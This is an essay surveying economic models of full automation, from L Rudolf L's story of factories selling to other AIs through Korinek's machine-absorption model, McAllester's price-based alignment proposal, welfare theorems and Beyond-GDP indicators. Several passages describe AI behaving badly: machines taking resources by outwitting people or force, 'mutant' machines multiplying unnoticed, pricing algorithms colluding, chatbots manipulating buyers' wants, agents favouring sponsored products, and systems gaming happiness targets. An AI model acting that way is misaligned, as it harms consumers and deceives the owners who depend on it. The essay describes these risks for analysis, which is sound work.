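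People's income can rise even as their share of the economy falls. An owner who loses 1% a year from a holding that grows at 20% still gets nearly 19% richer each year. Millidge thinks it possible that almost everyone will live in great abundance while their share of the economy approaches zero. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects wages to disappear but capital to keep paying significant income to its human owners, who would be only a small fraction of people. Ownership can therefore secure a good living for people who have property, a manager that pays them and a court that will enforce payment. It does much less to give them control over what the economy builds, and it provides nothing for people without property.

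### Who buys the toys?

L Rudolf L's short story *A Disneyland Without Children* describes a planet where owning things is no longer enough to get even a meal. Two astronauts, Alice and Charlie, find it covered in grey factories, with no lights on and nobody answering the radio. One factory makes purple plush toys by the million. Others make clothes that move between warehouses until machines recycle them, and electric cars that are recycled without ever being driven. The machines still send one another polite emails about furniture orders.

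In a cave the astronauts find a skeleton and a recording made up mostly of old headlines. Automated companies had earned investors 2.5 times the usual return, and growth had reached 21% a year. Later, people struggled to book train tickets because companies preferred "more lucrative" AI customers. Experts blamed reported mass starvation on farming companies moving into industries that made better use of land. The recording ends with the alien whose skeleton they found, then close to death. "On paper, I am rich beyond all imagination," the alien says, but it cannot find food.

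A reader asked who was buying all this. L Rudolf L answered that the customers were other AIs, mostly acting for companies. A furniture maker's AI sells to a retailer's AI, which sells to an AI that somebody trained to keep offices well stocked and that still does so when the offices are empty. As human demand faded, AIs that found a place in a self-sustaining cycle would survive, and the others would drop out. He admitted that it wasn't obvious who would buy the plush toys, and suggested that a company might earn its money elsewhere and spend it on toys because of an old slogan about making fun products.

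After replacing its worn-out robots, the mine has 2,000 tonnes of steel a year to spare. Its owners could use that steel for cars and saucepans, but an AI with a fixed liking for toys could use it for toy factories and keep the mine going just as well. Selling toys requires a buyer with a surplus and a reason to spend it on them, but that buyer doesn't have to be human.

The toy-making might not last, because a company that spends its surplus on toys stays the same size, while a rival that puts everything into robots grows by 20% a year and could eventually outbid it for ore. L Rudolf L's account of which AIs survive seems to make his own toy factory unlikely to last, unless competition has stopped. He says he chose the story's loops for variety and storytelling value, and that he was assuming technical progress had stopped.

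The same reader asked why shareholders didn't sell when they saw where things were heading. L Rudolf L replied that another buyer, perhaps an automated hedge fund, would have bought the shares, and that the companies could have carried on even if the price had fallen. This is also a problem for Alexander's shareholders of last resort. Selling doesn't stop the loop, so owners who want to stop it have to keep their shares and vote together, which is difficult while growth is 21% and the harm is still only a forecast.

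The reader also doubted that the AIs would be so literal-minded, because language models already understand what people mean by maximising shareholder value. L Rudolf L replied that a system can use the phrase correctly, including what it implies about social responsibility, and still take actions with terrible results. That seems fair. The emails in the story are sensible, and an AI could understand its instructions fully and still keep reordering office chairs after everyone has left.

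The starving owner is harder to explain. When farmland goes to the highest bidder, poor people starve first, and a very rich person should be able to outbid a toy factory for a wheat field. For the richest person to go hungry, either the companies never pay their owners, so the owner can't spend the wealth, or nobody will sell food to a person at any price. Murphy's theory doesn't account for sellers who refuse the highest bid, but a wholesaler whose software accepts orders only from registered companies would refuse any bid from a person.

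## Economic models in which machines are the only consumers

The toy factories in L Rudolf L's story keep running without any human customers. At the start of the twentieth century, economists were already arguing about whether an economy could do that. Some Marxists expected capitalism to break down because its workers were too poor to buy what it produced. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky disagreed, arguing in German books of 1901 and 1905 that companies could make up for missing customers by selling more machines to each other.

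### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Tugan-Baranovsky worked from tables in Marx's *Capital* that separate the production of machines and materials from the production of consumer goods. Suppose an economy makes $60 billion of consumer goods and $40 billion of machines a year, and people then cut their spending to $30 billion. If production stays the same, half of the consumer goods go unsold. But if company owners spend the other $30 billion on machines, and enough workers and equipment move into making them, the economy can produce $30 billion of consumer goods and $70 billion of machines and sell everything. He concluded that low consumption never causes a glut by itself, and that gluts happen when companies make things in the wrong proportions.

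Tugan-Baranovsky then asked what would happen "If all workers except one disappear and are replaced by machines", in a passage that Sweezy (1970) translates in *The Theory of Capitalist Development*. The last worker would run all the machinery, using it to make new machines and consumer goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists also wanted to consume less, the economy could use coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals ran out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like "the greatest nonsense", but insisted that it was true. He didn't expect workers to disappear, and used this extreme case only to show that his theory still held. The American economist John Bates Clark had described something similar in 1898, with capitalists building "more mills that should make more mills for ever", and had also called it unreal.

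Marxists of every kind hated Tugan-Baranovsky's idea. Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital*, asked whom all this production was for. The coal industry expands to supply the iron industry, which supplies the machine makers, which supply the makers of consumer goods, who supply the growing number of miners and ironworkers. She called this an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air". Tugan-Baranovsky's only proof was a table of figures, which Luxemburg pointed out could be extended for as long as there was ink and paper. She thought capitalism could grow only by selling to customers outside it, such as peasants and people in countries that were not yet capitalist.

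Her question is a good one, but it doesn't show that the merry-go-round would stop. The Bolshevik economist Nikolai Bukharin came closer to a practical objection in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925). Real machines have particular uses, he argued, so a boom in textile machinery eventually produces a flood of cloth, and if nobody buys the cloth there is a crash. He accepted that a completely closed circle of coal and iron could never run out of customers, because too much iron would just mean too little coal. But he agreed that such a circle would be pointless, because it would have nothing to do with human needs, and he thought its one remaining worker might as well spend the day spitting at the ceiling.

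In *The Problem of Effective Demand with Tugan-Baranovski and Rosa Luxemburg* (1967), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki pointed out that Tugan-Baranovsky had shown that enough investment would keep the factories busy, but had not explained why anyone would invest that much. Suppose 3% of the equipment wears out each year and companies want 4% growth, so they buy new equipment worth 7% of what they have. If they become willing to buy only 6%, orders fall by a seventh. The machine makers lay people off, those people spend less, and the drop in sales makes companies even less willing to invest. Kalecki saw no reason why growth should always return. New inventions give companies a reason to buy equipment, but possibly not enough to keep every factory busy.

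Automation could remove this obstacle. Human owners stop ordering machines when sales look poor, but an AI manager with a fixed instruction to reinvest 7% a year would keep ordering them. If every company's manager had the same instruction, and they kept the proportions right, the companies would buy every machine they produced. Kalecki's objection is therefore much stronger against the capitalism of 1905 than against the steel and robot loop that Alexander imagined.

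### Workers' food as an input

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) described an economy in which companies make goods from other goods. The production loop can involve as few as two goods, each needed to make the other. He wanted to know which production methods such an economy would use, how fast it could grow, and what prices and interest rate would accompany that growth. He first presented the paper at Princeton in 1932.

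Each method turns a fixed list of inputs into a fixed list of outputs over one year. The growth factor α is the number by which the whole economy multiplies each year, so α = 1.05 means 5% growth. The interest factor β works the same way for money. Two conditions have to hold:

α × (amount of each good used up) ≤ amount of that good produced

β × (cost of each method's inputs) ≥ value of its outputs

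The first condition means this year's output has to cover the inputs for next year's larger production. If the economy produces more of a good than anyone can use, the good's price is zero. The second condition means no production method can earn more than the rate of interest, and companies abandon any method that earns less. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists, that α and β are equal, and that the available technology alone determines them.

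In this model, people appear only as a cost of production. The necessities that workers consume are inputs, like coal for a furnace, and companies reinvest all income beyond what those necessities cost.

Suppose an economy has a single good that people can eat and companies can use as fuel or make into tools. The only known method of producing it uses 80 units for tools and fuel and 20 to feed the workers, and yields 110, so the economy grows by 10% a year. Then someone invents robots that do the workers' jobs and need only 10 units to run and maintain. Now 90 units produce 110, and both growth and the interest rate rise to 22%. The old method still turns 100 units into 110, but at the new interest rate it would have to produce 122 to break even. Companies therefore stop using it, even though it could have fed people indefinitely.

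Von Neumann was simplifying to isolate a mathematical problem and did not predict such an economy. The result depends on his assumption that owners never spend their profits on themselves. He also assumed that labour and natural resources could expand without limit. With unlimited land, people who lost their jobs could take some tools and start farming somewhere else, and the robots' faster growth need not harm them.

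### People and machines on the same land

In two 2018 conference presentations, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* and *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, the economist Anton Korinek described people and machines in exactly the same terms. He uses "artificially intelligent agent" to mean a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, according to the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*.

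Economists usually count a worker's bread as consumption and a new robot as investment. Korinek counts both as absorption, the resources that a person or a machine uses to maintain itself, improve or multiply. Both also supply labour. The model is short:

Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y

Output Y depends on human labour Lʰ and machine labour Lᵐ, their respective productivities Aʰ and Aᵐ, and a resource in fixed supply, T, such as land or energy. People absorb Xʰ of the output and machines absorb the rest, Xᵐ. Each population grows if its members absorb more than they need for subsistence, and shrinks if they absorb less.

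In Korinek's simplest version, machines can do anything people can, and output is Y = Tᵅ(AʰLʰ + AᵐLᵐ)¹⁻ᵅ. The table gives some of the populations that the land can support permanently under illustrative assumptions. Land (T) is 1 and α is ½, so half of all income goes to landowners. A person and a machine need the same amount to keep going, but the machine does four times as much work. Output is measured as the number of people or machines it could maintain.

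| Machines | People | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.67 million | 1.33 million | 2 million |
| 2 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| 4 million | 0 | 4 million |

The first machines help people because each one produces more than it absorbs. But land is fixed, so each additional machine adds less than the one before. After about 670,000 machines, the next one absorbs more than it adds, and the difference has to come from people. Output continues to rise until there are 4 million machines and no people left.

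Less productive machines wouldn't help people even at the start. In this example, a machine that did the same work as a person would add half of what it absorbs, so machines help people only if they do more than twice as much work as a person. Korinek's general condition is (1 − α)Aᵐ/sᵐ > Aʰ/sʰ, where sᵐ and sʰ are the amounts that a machine and a person need to subsist.

The trade-off doesn't depend on the population growing whenever people get richer. Real populations don't always do so, and birth rates in rich countries are low. If the number of people stayed at a million, the best number of machines for them would be 750,000, and each person could have 25% more than before. Any more machines would reduce that gain.

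Wages fall even while machines make people better off overall. Without machines, each person earns half of what they need from work and half from land. With 670,000 machines, wages cover only a quarter, and income from land covers the rest. People gain as landowners but lose as workers, so anyone who owned no land would already be worse off.

The last row is Korinek's answer to Luxemburg. He calls it a fallacy that people are needed to provide demand, because the machines themselves absorb what the economy produces. Absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness, and he gives the example of computer viruses, which already do it. He concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". Here "for" means only that the machines use up the output. Bostrom asks whether this does the machines any good, and the equations have no bearing on that question.

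In Korinek's model, human wages and population both fall towards zero as machines keep getting more productive, except in three cases. People survive if they keep all the income from land, so that machines never own any, if machines have no use for the resources that go into human goods, or if machines need something that takes human labour to make. Owning the land protects people's lives better than it protects their wages. If the machines in the example became 100 times as productive as a person, wages would cover 1% of what people need, but the land could support about 25 million people.

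### What a plot of land earns

Suppose a plot of land can either feed one person for a year or earn $50,000 in that year by powering AI. The landowner will grow food only if it pays at least as well, so a year's food for one person has to cost at least $50,000. A worker who earns $30,000 can't afford that, but someone who owns a plot can just about manage, either by growing their own food or by renting out the land and buying food. If AI companies start offering $100,000, the owner can still eat, but the worker needs twice as much money as before.

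Food may get much cheaper before this happens. Say that a year's food used to cost $5,000, of which $500 was rent and the rest was labour. If robots do the farm work for $500, the price falls to $1,000. Food will cost more than it did originally only when the rent rises above $4,500. Automation could therefore price people out of food shortly after years of falling prices had given them good reason to think it benefited them.

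Once a machine can do a job, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, even in a booming economy. Suppose one plot of land can feed a person for a year, and a machine can do a year of that person's work on the power from a tenth of a plot. If a plot rents for $50,000 a year, a year's food costs $50,000, but the most anyone will pay for the work is $5,000, ignoring the cost of the hardware. If the rent doubles, the maximum wage doubles to $10,000, but food also doubles to $100,000, so the wage still buys only a tenth of the food the person needs. People can live on their wages only if a machine needs at least as much land to do their work as they need to feed themselves.

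This also means the result could easily go the other way. If a plot fed 50 people instead of one, a year's food would cost about $1,000 at the original rent, and the $5,000 wage would buy it five times over. The example therefore doesn't show that people will starve, because the outcome depends on whether it takes more land to feed a person or to replace one, and that can't be inferred from economic growth.

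### Whether machines keep what they earn

A data centre that pays $50,000 to rent land does so because it has customers. If those customers are people, rich people are outbidding poor people for the land. That could be terrible for the poor, but machines aren't the only consumers in such an economy. For that, they would have to spend money on their own account, and at present whatever an AI system earns belongs to the person or company that owns it.

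In Korinek's equations, no separate owner can take the machines' earnings and spend them on something else. An economy can end up in any row of the table, depending on who gets the income from the land. If people get all of it, the economy stays in the second row, the best one for people. Korinek says we can think of the machines in that row as human property, or as free but "broke", since they earn only what they need to keep running. The model therefore shows that a machine-only economy could support itself, but not how likely people are to give up the land.

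Korinek suggests that machines that could own things might get richer than people by being more productive or more patient, or might get resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. He also thinks that large technology companies may be an early form of this, since they spend heavily on improving themselves while their shareholders have little control. The Darden School of Business, where he worked, reported that such companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. It also gave his estimate that the machines' part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human part had almost stagnated.

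The servers are weak evidence for machines that keep their earnings, because they belonged to companies with human shareholders and ran services for human users. Korinek's other signs, such as a falling labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) and expensive land in Silicon Valley, fit his model but have many other possible explanations.

The "machines" in the model could also be people. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have considered a future in which the richest people enhance their minds and bodies until they are in effect a separate species. These people would bid for land against everyone else, as the machines do in the model, and the economy would still have human consumers, though not many.

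Machines might also take resources without having property rights. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either consumer goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than they should. If buyers can't reliably tell these from normal machines, prices stop directing resources where they are useful, and the usual argument that competitive markets are efficient fails. A company could keep paying for such machines, believing they worked for it. This is a more plausible route to a machine-only economy than a law that lets robots own farmland, but it requires that owners not notice for a long time that they are getting fewer goods.

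More productive technology does not guarantee that the economy grows. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, constructs an idealised economy in which it doesn't. Barkan also criticises two assumptions that economists often make when they model AI: that people supply the same amount of labour whatever the wage, and that a single average household can represent everybody. The average household loses its job to robots but also owns them, so its dividends make up for its lost wages. If one household had the job and another owned the robots, the first would be left with no income, but the average would not show this.

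### Korinek's three remedies

Korinek proposes subsistence incomes, property that only humans can hold, and steering technology in a direction better for people. In his model, the danger comes from competition over things in fixed supply, so a remedy has to secure people's share of them or reduce how much people need.

A subsistence income would have to rise with the price of food. In the land example, it would be $50,000 a year, then $100,000 if the rent doubled. A tax on wages couldn't fund this, because wages would be too low. A tax on rent could, because it would raise more money as rents rose. If there were ten plots for every person, a 10% tax on the rent would pay for everyone's food however high the rent went. The government would need to keep enough power over the landowners to collect the tax, and people would depend completely on the payment.

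Reserving property for humans would protect them more directly. Suppose the law gave each person a plot of land and banned its use for AI. Data centre operators could no longer bid for that land, so the price of food would fall back to roughly what it costs to grow. But each owner would be giving up the chance to earn $50,000 a year, and many would want to get around the rule. If the law let them sell, some would do so, spend the money, and end up with no land and no way to buy food. Korinek specifies "restricted" property rights, and a ban on selling is one restriction that would prevent this.

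Steering technology could mean developing machines that need people's help, which would keep wages up as long as the machines couldn't work without it. That seems hard to sustain, since any company that removed the need for human help would save money. Reducing the land that people need may be easier, because farmers already have reason to want higher yields. A crop that fed 50 people from a plot would cut the price of a year's food in the example from $50,000 to about $1,000, without taking land from the machines.

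## Whether prices still measure human welfare under full automation

Korinek's machines use up whatever resources they can get. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, the computer scientist David McAllester (2026) starts from the opposite case, in which AI does all the production and management and is supposed to do it for people. He proposes that such an economy should maximise what people consume, with each good weighted by its market price. If a car sells for $20,000 and a loaf of bread for $2, one car counts as much as 10,000 loaves. McAllester compares buying things to voting on what the economy should make.

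### Producing what people pay for

The model has a list of goods and a list of processes that turn some goods into others. The net production of good i is what remains after the processes have taken what they need:

xᵢ = Endowᵢ + Σₖ zₖ(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ)

Endowᵢ is the natural supply of good i, which matters for things like ore and land. Process k runs at rate zₖ, and at a rate of 1 it produces Outₖᵢ of the good and uses up Inₖᵢ. A plan is feasible if no good has negative net production. McAllester calls a good internal if its net production is zero, meaning the processes use up all of it, and external if some is left over for people to buy.

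The aim is to maximise Σpᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ is the price at which people buy exactly the amount on offer. Nobody offers internal goods to people, so McAllester sets their price in this sum to zero.

Even if an AI calculated the whole plan centrally, the best plan would look just like a market. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who invented a method for such calculations in 1939, showed this. In McAllester's version, a plan is optimal exactly when there are prices for the internal goods at which every running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Economists call these shadow prices because they come from the calculation rather than from trades. "Optimal" here means only that no small change to the plan would raise the total at current prices.

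Suppose an economy has 1,000 tonnes of ore a year. A smelter turns 2 tonnes of ore into 1 tonne of steel, and a factory turns 1 tonne of steel into a car. People buy the resulting 500 cars at $20,000 each. The factory breaks even if steel costs $20,000 a tonne, and the smelter then breaks even if ore costs $10,000 a tonne. Suppose someone then designs a factory that needs only 0.8 tonnes of steel per car. At these prices it would spend $16,000 on steel and make a $4,000 profit on each car, so the original production plan isn't optimal and the new factory should replace the old one.

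The smelter and the factory both break even, but the owners of the ore get rich. The ore is worth 1,000 × $10,000, or $10 million, which is everything that people spent on cars. In any optimal plan in this model, all the money goes to whoever owns the natural resources. Since nobody earns a wage, people can afford cars only if they own some of the ore or get a share from someone who does.

The economy could also contain a closed loop. A robot factory uses 10 tonnes of steel and some coal to make each robot, and the robots only dig coal for that factory. It makes 20 robots a year to replace 20 that wear out. That takes 200 tonnes of steel, so people get 200 fewer cars.

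| | All steel goes into cars | Loop takes 200 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Cars sold to people | 500 | 300 |
| Consumption at market prices | $10 million | $6 million |
| New robots, valued at the cost of their steel | $0 | $4 million |
| GDP | $10 million | $10 million |

The net production of robots and coal is zero, so the loop adds nothing to McAllester's total. But it adds $4 million to GDP as investment, which exactly offsets the value of the missing cars.

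The loop also fails Kantorovich's test. With steel at $20,000 a tonne, the robot factory and the coal mine together lose $200,000 on every robot, whatever they charge each other. They could break even only if they used nothing that anybody else needed. But the test rules out the loop because McAllester lets only people's purchases set the prices. In a real market, an AI-run fund's own money would count like anyone else's, so a fund buying robots could pay enough to make the loop profitable.

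The model also leaves out the future, so it doesn't count the benefit when owners build robots now to have more cars later. It can also leave out things that people would like but can't yet buy. Suppose a tonne of steel would make $25,000 worth of saucepans. The economy should switch from cars to saucepans, but the price of saucepans is zero while nobody sells them, so the plan still passes the test. McAllester acknowledges this gap. An AI planner would have to keep putting new products on sale to find out what people would pay for them, much as companies do now.

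### What the First Welfare Theorem proves

McAllester assumes that serving buyers is a good way to serve people. The usual argument for this is the First Welfare Theorem, which states that a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Quint (2014) proves it in about a page in the lecture notes *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*.

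In equilibrium, consumers buy the best things they can afford, firms make as much profit as they can, and supply equals demand for every good. The theorem assumes that buyers and sellers are too small to affect prices, and that some small change in what a consumer has could always make them happier. It also assumes that every good has a price, that people's wants are fixed, and that their welfare depends only on what they themselves consume.

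The proof is by contradiction. If the theorem were false, another arrangement of the economy would make one person, whom Quint calls Bob, better off and nobody worse off. Bob's new purchases must cost more than his old ones, or he would have bought them already. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as before, because otherwise they could have bought something just as good and spent the change on something better. So the new arrangement is worth more in total at current prices. The natural resources are the same, so some firm must be producing something more profitable than it does now. But every firm was already making the largest profit it could, so no such arrangement exists.

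The proof doesn't require anyone to work. Quint describes a firm only by which inputs it can turn into which outputs, and consumers get their money from things they own and from their shares in firms. Full automation alone therefore doesn't invalidate the theorem. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists or that an economy would reach it, and Quint gives simple examples with no equilibrium.

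An economy can also be Pareto efficient while people starve. Suppose robots can do 1,000 days of work a year for two people, at $1 a day. A day's work produces either a bag of rice or a small part of a yacht. Each person needs 100 bags of rice to survive and spends anything left over on yachts.

| | Owner's income | Other person's income | Rice for the other person | Total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
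| No redistribution | $990 | $10 | 10 bags | $1,000 |
| 20% tax, shared equally | $892 | $108 | 100 bags | $1,000 |
| Equal incomes | $500 | $500 | 100 bags | $1,000 |

All three outcomes are efficient. The first is efficient even though the second person starves, because giving them another bag of rice would take a day of yacht-building away from the owner. It would also be efficient if the second person had no income and got no rice. McAllester's total is the same in every row, so an AI that maximised it would have no reason to choose one outcome over another.

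McAllester recognises the problem but sets it aside. He notes that if purchases are votes, rich people get more of them, although poor people's needs are more pressing and perhaps ought to count for more. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. Their votes would be equal only if nobody had any other income. In the second row, each person gets a $100 basic income, which is enough to prevent starvation, but the owner still has eight times as much say over what the robots make. McAllester mentions differences in health as another difficulty. Even equal incomes wouldn't be fair to someone who had to spend half of theirs on medicine.

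### When the conditions fail

Suppose an automated steelworks makes a profit of $10 million a year but pollutes a river, doing $15 million of damage to 15,000 people downstream. Counting both the profit and the damage, everyone together is $5 million worse off. Making the company pay for the damage needn't shut it down. If a $3 million filter would prevent $12 million of the damage, the company would install it, pay for the remaining $3 million of damage, and still make $4 million.

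Some real industries cause more pollution damage than they add to GDP. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) calculates this damage by multiplying each American industry's emissions by the estimated harm from one more unit of pollution. The damage exceeded value added, the industry's contribution to GDP, for waste incineration, sewage treatment, quarrying, marinas, and oil- and coal-fired power plants. For coal power, it was between 0.8 and 5.6 times value added. The paper warns, in a passage quoted by the climate website Skeptical Science, that the country wouldn't necessarily be better off without these industries, since prices would change if they had to pay for the damage. The figures mean that these industries pollute too much, but the country still needs services such as sewage treatment.

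AI managers could make this problem worse by finding loopholes, as Alexander feared, but AI could also make it easier for victims to strike a deal. The filter would cost the people downstream $200 each and save them $800 each, but organising 15,000 people might cost more than the filter. Organising them might cost very little if everyone had an AI agent to negotiate for them. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the optimistic case for this kind of bargaining, which is named after the economist Ronald Coase. Even if negotiation were cheap, each person would do best by letting the other 14,999 pay, and someone with no income couldn't pay $200 however good their agent was. If the law gave residents a right to clean water, the company would have to pay them instead.

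Some useful trades never happen because there is no market for them. A translator might want insurance against losing their job to AI, and a data centre owner, who would gain if that happened, might be glad to sell it. But an insurer can't easily tell whether AI took the job or the translator stopped looking for work. Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, discusses a theorem he had proved with Bruce Greenwald, which shows that economies with imperfect information and some missing markets are generally inefficient. Even a government that knew no more than the traders could generally improve on the outcome.

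AI seems most likely to help by lowering the cost of transactions. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make it cheaper to find out what people want, check who they are and enforce contracts, so markets could open that would cost too much to run today. They also expect new problems. For example, landlords may each get thousands of applications if applying for a flat takes no effort, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare. They leave open whether people would gain overall.

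Market power is a particular danger for a planner that follows McAllester's aim too literally. Suppose people would buy 500 cars at $20,000 each, or 400 at $30,000. Making 400 cars instead of 500 raises the total sales value from $10 million to $12 million but leaves people with fewer cars. McAllester's test avoids this by treating prices as fixed whenever it evaluates a small change, as a small company would. A single AI that ran the whole car industry could predict how its output would affect prices, so its designers would have to stop it from using those predictions.

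Separate AI systems can also keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price, and cite evidence that this also happened at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms don't experiment enough, since a program that loses money the first few times it undercuts a rival may never try it again. AI can also help buyers. In one model, an AI forces a monopolist to lower its prices by choosing which products to recommend. AI's effect on market power probably depends on whether buyers or sellers have the better systems. Fixing market power alone can also make other problems worse. A polluting steel monopoly makes less steel than competing firms would, so breaking it up could increase river pollution even as it lowers the price of steel.

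The theorem also takes people's wants as given, which is hard to defend when the seller can change them. If a chatbot persuades someone that a bottle of vitamins they valued at $5 is worth $50, and they buy it for $30, they have gained $20 by their new valuation but lost $25 by their old one. In prices and sales figures, the purchase looks only like a gain. Ruan argues more generally that a system can get very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

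AI would probably worsen this failure more than the others, because a company can now tailor its persuasion to each customer at almost no cost. A buyer's own agent could help by ignoring the sales pitch, but the buyer has to know whose interests it serves. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* gives the example of a shopping agent that saves its user hours and finds a price they like. The user can't tell whether it found the best offer or favoured a sponsored product.

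### Perrier's version of the theorem

Economists usually assume that only people, not tools, make choices. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the First Welfare Theorem for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. Some AI systems in that economy make choices for others, and some might have interests of their own.

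Perrier always counts people's welfare and gives every AI system one of four labels. A tool, such as a welding robot, does what it is set to do. A delegate chooses for someone else, whom Perrier calls its principal, and its goals may differ from what is good for that person. An agent makes its own economic decisions, and its welfare counts for that reason. A welfare subject's welfare counts on moral grounds, for instance because it can suffer, even if it makes no economic decisions. (Elsewhere, "welfare subject" usually covers both of the last two categories.)

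Whether a market counts as efficient depends on how the law labels AI systems. If lawmakers class a million AI accountants as tools, a market that makes them miserable can still be efficient, because their misery is left out of the calculation. Under a label that counts their welfare, the same market might be very inefficient. Perrier requires only that the labels be settled before trade begins, and doesn't answer Bostrom's question about who is there to benefit.

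For delegates, the important quantity is the gap between the goal the delegate pursues, U, and the principal's welfare, W:

D = U − W

Suppose a family's shopping agent chooses between two baskets of groceries at the same price. Basket A is worth 80 to the family and basket B is worth 70, but the agent scores them at 78 and 85. It buys B, and the family loses 10. The gap between the agent's score and the family's value is −2 for A and +15 for B. Perrier proves that the loss can't be greater than the gap for the basket the agent chose minus the gap for the best basket, which is 17 here. A constant gap therefore does no harm, so an agent that overrated every basket by 50 points would still buy the right one.

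When one delegate hires another, their gaps add up. Suppose the shopping agent leaves the choice to a comparison service that scores basket A at 79 and basket B at 75. The agent's score for B was 15 points above the family's own valuation, and the service's score is 10 points below the agent's, so the total gap is +5. The service buys A, which the family wanted. In Alexander's story of a hundred companies, every layer lost a bit more of what people wanted, but in Perrier's sum the errors can cancel. Only the last delegate's gap from the family's valuation matters, because that delegate makes the purchase. The family can therefore check the groceries that arrive without understanding every system in between.

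Perrier's theorem keeps the old conditions about prices and wants and adds several for AI. Delegates must either aim for what is best for their principals or face a charge that makes them choose it. Nobody may manipulate other people's wants unless they pay for the effect or the law regulates it. Rights that affect welfare, such as a right to refuse monitoring, need a price or legal protection. Buyers must be able to check a product's origin and quality, and who is liable for it.

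The last of these could be hard to meet. Suppose a charger with a proper safety test is worth $100 to buyers and costs $70 to make, while an untested one is worth $20. If AI can forge perfect certificates and half the chargers are untested, buyers will pay only $60 for any of them. The honest makers lose money and leave, so nobody can buy a safe charger even though people would pay enough to cover its cost. Ely and Szentes's "mutant" machines, which buyers also can't reliably spot, are a more extreme case. According to Hadfield and Koh, people consume nothing in every stable outcome of that model.

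The theorem contains little new mathematics. Perrier acknowledges that the proof is the classical one, applied to bundles that contain rights as well as goods. It repeats Quint's argument about Bob, and it gives the classical result if every AI system is a tool and the other conditions hold. The result depends heavily on those conditions. The one about delegates, for example, assumes that someone has already found a charge that makes a badly aimed AI choose what its principal would want, and finding that charge is a large part of the problem of aligning AI with people.

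The theorem is more useful as a checklist of conditions to examine when an automated market works badly. If a condition fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perrier accepts the objection that unfaithful delegates, manipulation and forged information are familiar market failures, but replies that AI would make them far more common.

### Redistribution and the second theorem

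In the rice example, a government that wants equal incomes can take $490 from the owner, give it to the starving person and leave the rest to the market. The Second Welfare Theorem shows that, under some extra conditions, redistribution like this can achieve any efficient outcome, so a society can decide what is fair without having to plan production.

In practice, redistribution has side effects, such as discouraging work when wages are taxed. Stiglitz considers such problems serious enough that fairness and efficiency can't be treated separately. Full automation might remove the problem with taxing wages, since nobody would earn them. In the car example, the income goes to the owners of the ore, and taxing it wouldn't reduce how much ore is in the ground. The technical case for redistribution could therefore get stronger as people needed it more.

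A companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), explains why money might still not be enough. It considers rights that no amount of goods can replace. Someone who values privacy may consider no sum fair compensation for constant surveillance, so a government has to protect the right directly. Also, if a persuasive AI can change what people want after they receive their $490 and before they go shopping, the payment may not lead to the outcome the government planned.

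There are other difficulties if AI systems themselves count. A system might want different things in different contexts, so that no single set of wants describes it, or it might rewrite its own goals. If it copied itself, the government would have to decide whether to treat the two copies as one recipient or two. Perrier argues that institutions would have to settle these questions before the standard proof could work, but doesn't rule out that another method could succeed without settling them.

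The mathematics again mostly adapts existing results, including an encouraging one about all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to move to a city. Such choices can make the standard proof fail, but in a very large population the jumps they cause average out.

### Measuring more than GDP

GDP was $10 million in the car economy whether people got 500 cars or 300, so governments that want to know how people are doing need other measures. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators to use alongside GDP. They cover health, education, work, security, how people feel about their lives, inequality, poverty and whether current living standards can last. Nearly half come from the UN's existing development goals, so many countries already collect the data.

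One of the group's examples is AI, which could make productivity grow much faster while large numbers of people lose their jobs. The group calls judging AI by GDP alone "myopic". It also notes that the Industrial Revolution eventually raised average incomes, but many people's living standards stagnated for decades first. GDP can also understate welfare, because it largely misses free digital services, which may be worth a lot to the people who use them.

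Ruan goes further and proposes defining value as whatever a system or company adds to people's lasting ability to live well. A gain in one area couldn't make up for falling below a critical level in another, so unlimited free entertainment wouldn't compensate for hunger. This definition handles the rice example better than McAllester's total does. But Ruan deliberately gives no formula, and an AI planner would need something more precise than a description of a good life.

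Using 31 indicators has a similar drawback, because somebody has to decide which matters more when health improves but security gets worse. A single index would build that decision into its weights, where it is harder to see. According to the United Nations (2026), member states disagree about whether to have one headline number, several or none. In November 2026 they began another round of talks, which should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and the UK tracks 59 measures of well-being.

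Any of these measures would also be risky as a target for a powerful AI. A system told to raise reported happiness might change people's answers without improving their lives, if that were easier. Prices are somewhat harder to manipulate this way because a buyer has to give something up, but the example of the vitamin buyer shows that this protection is limited.

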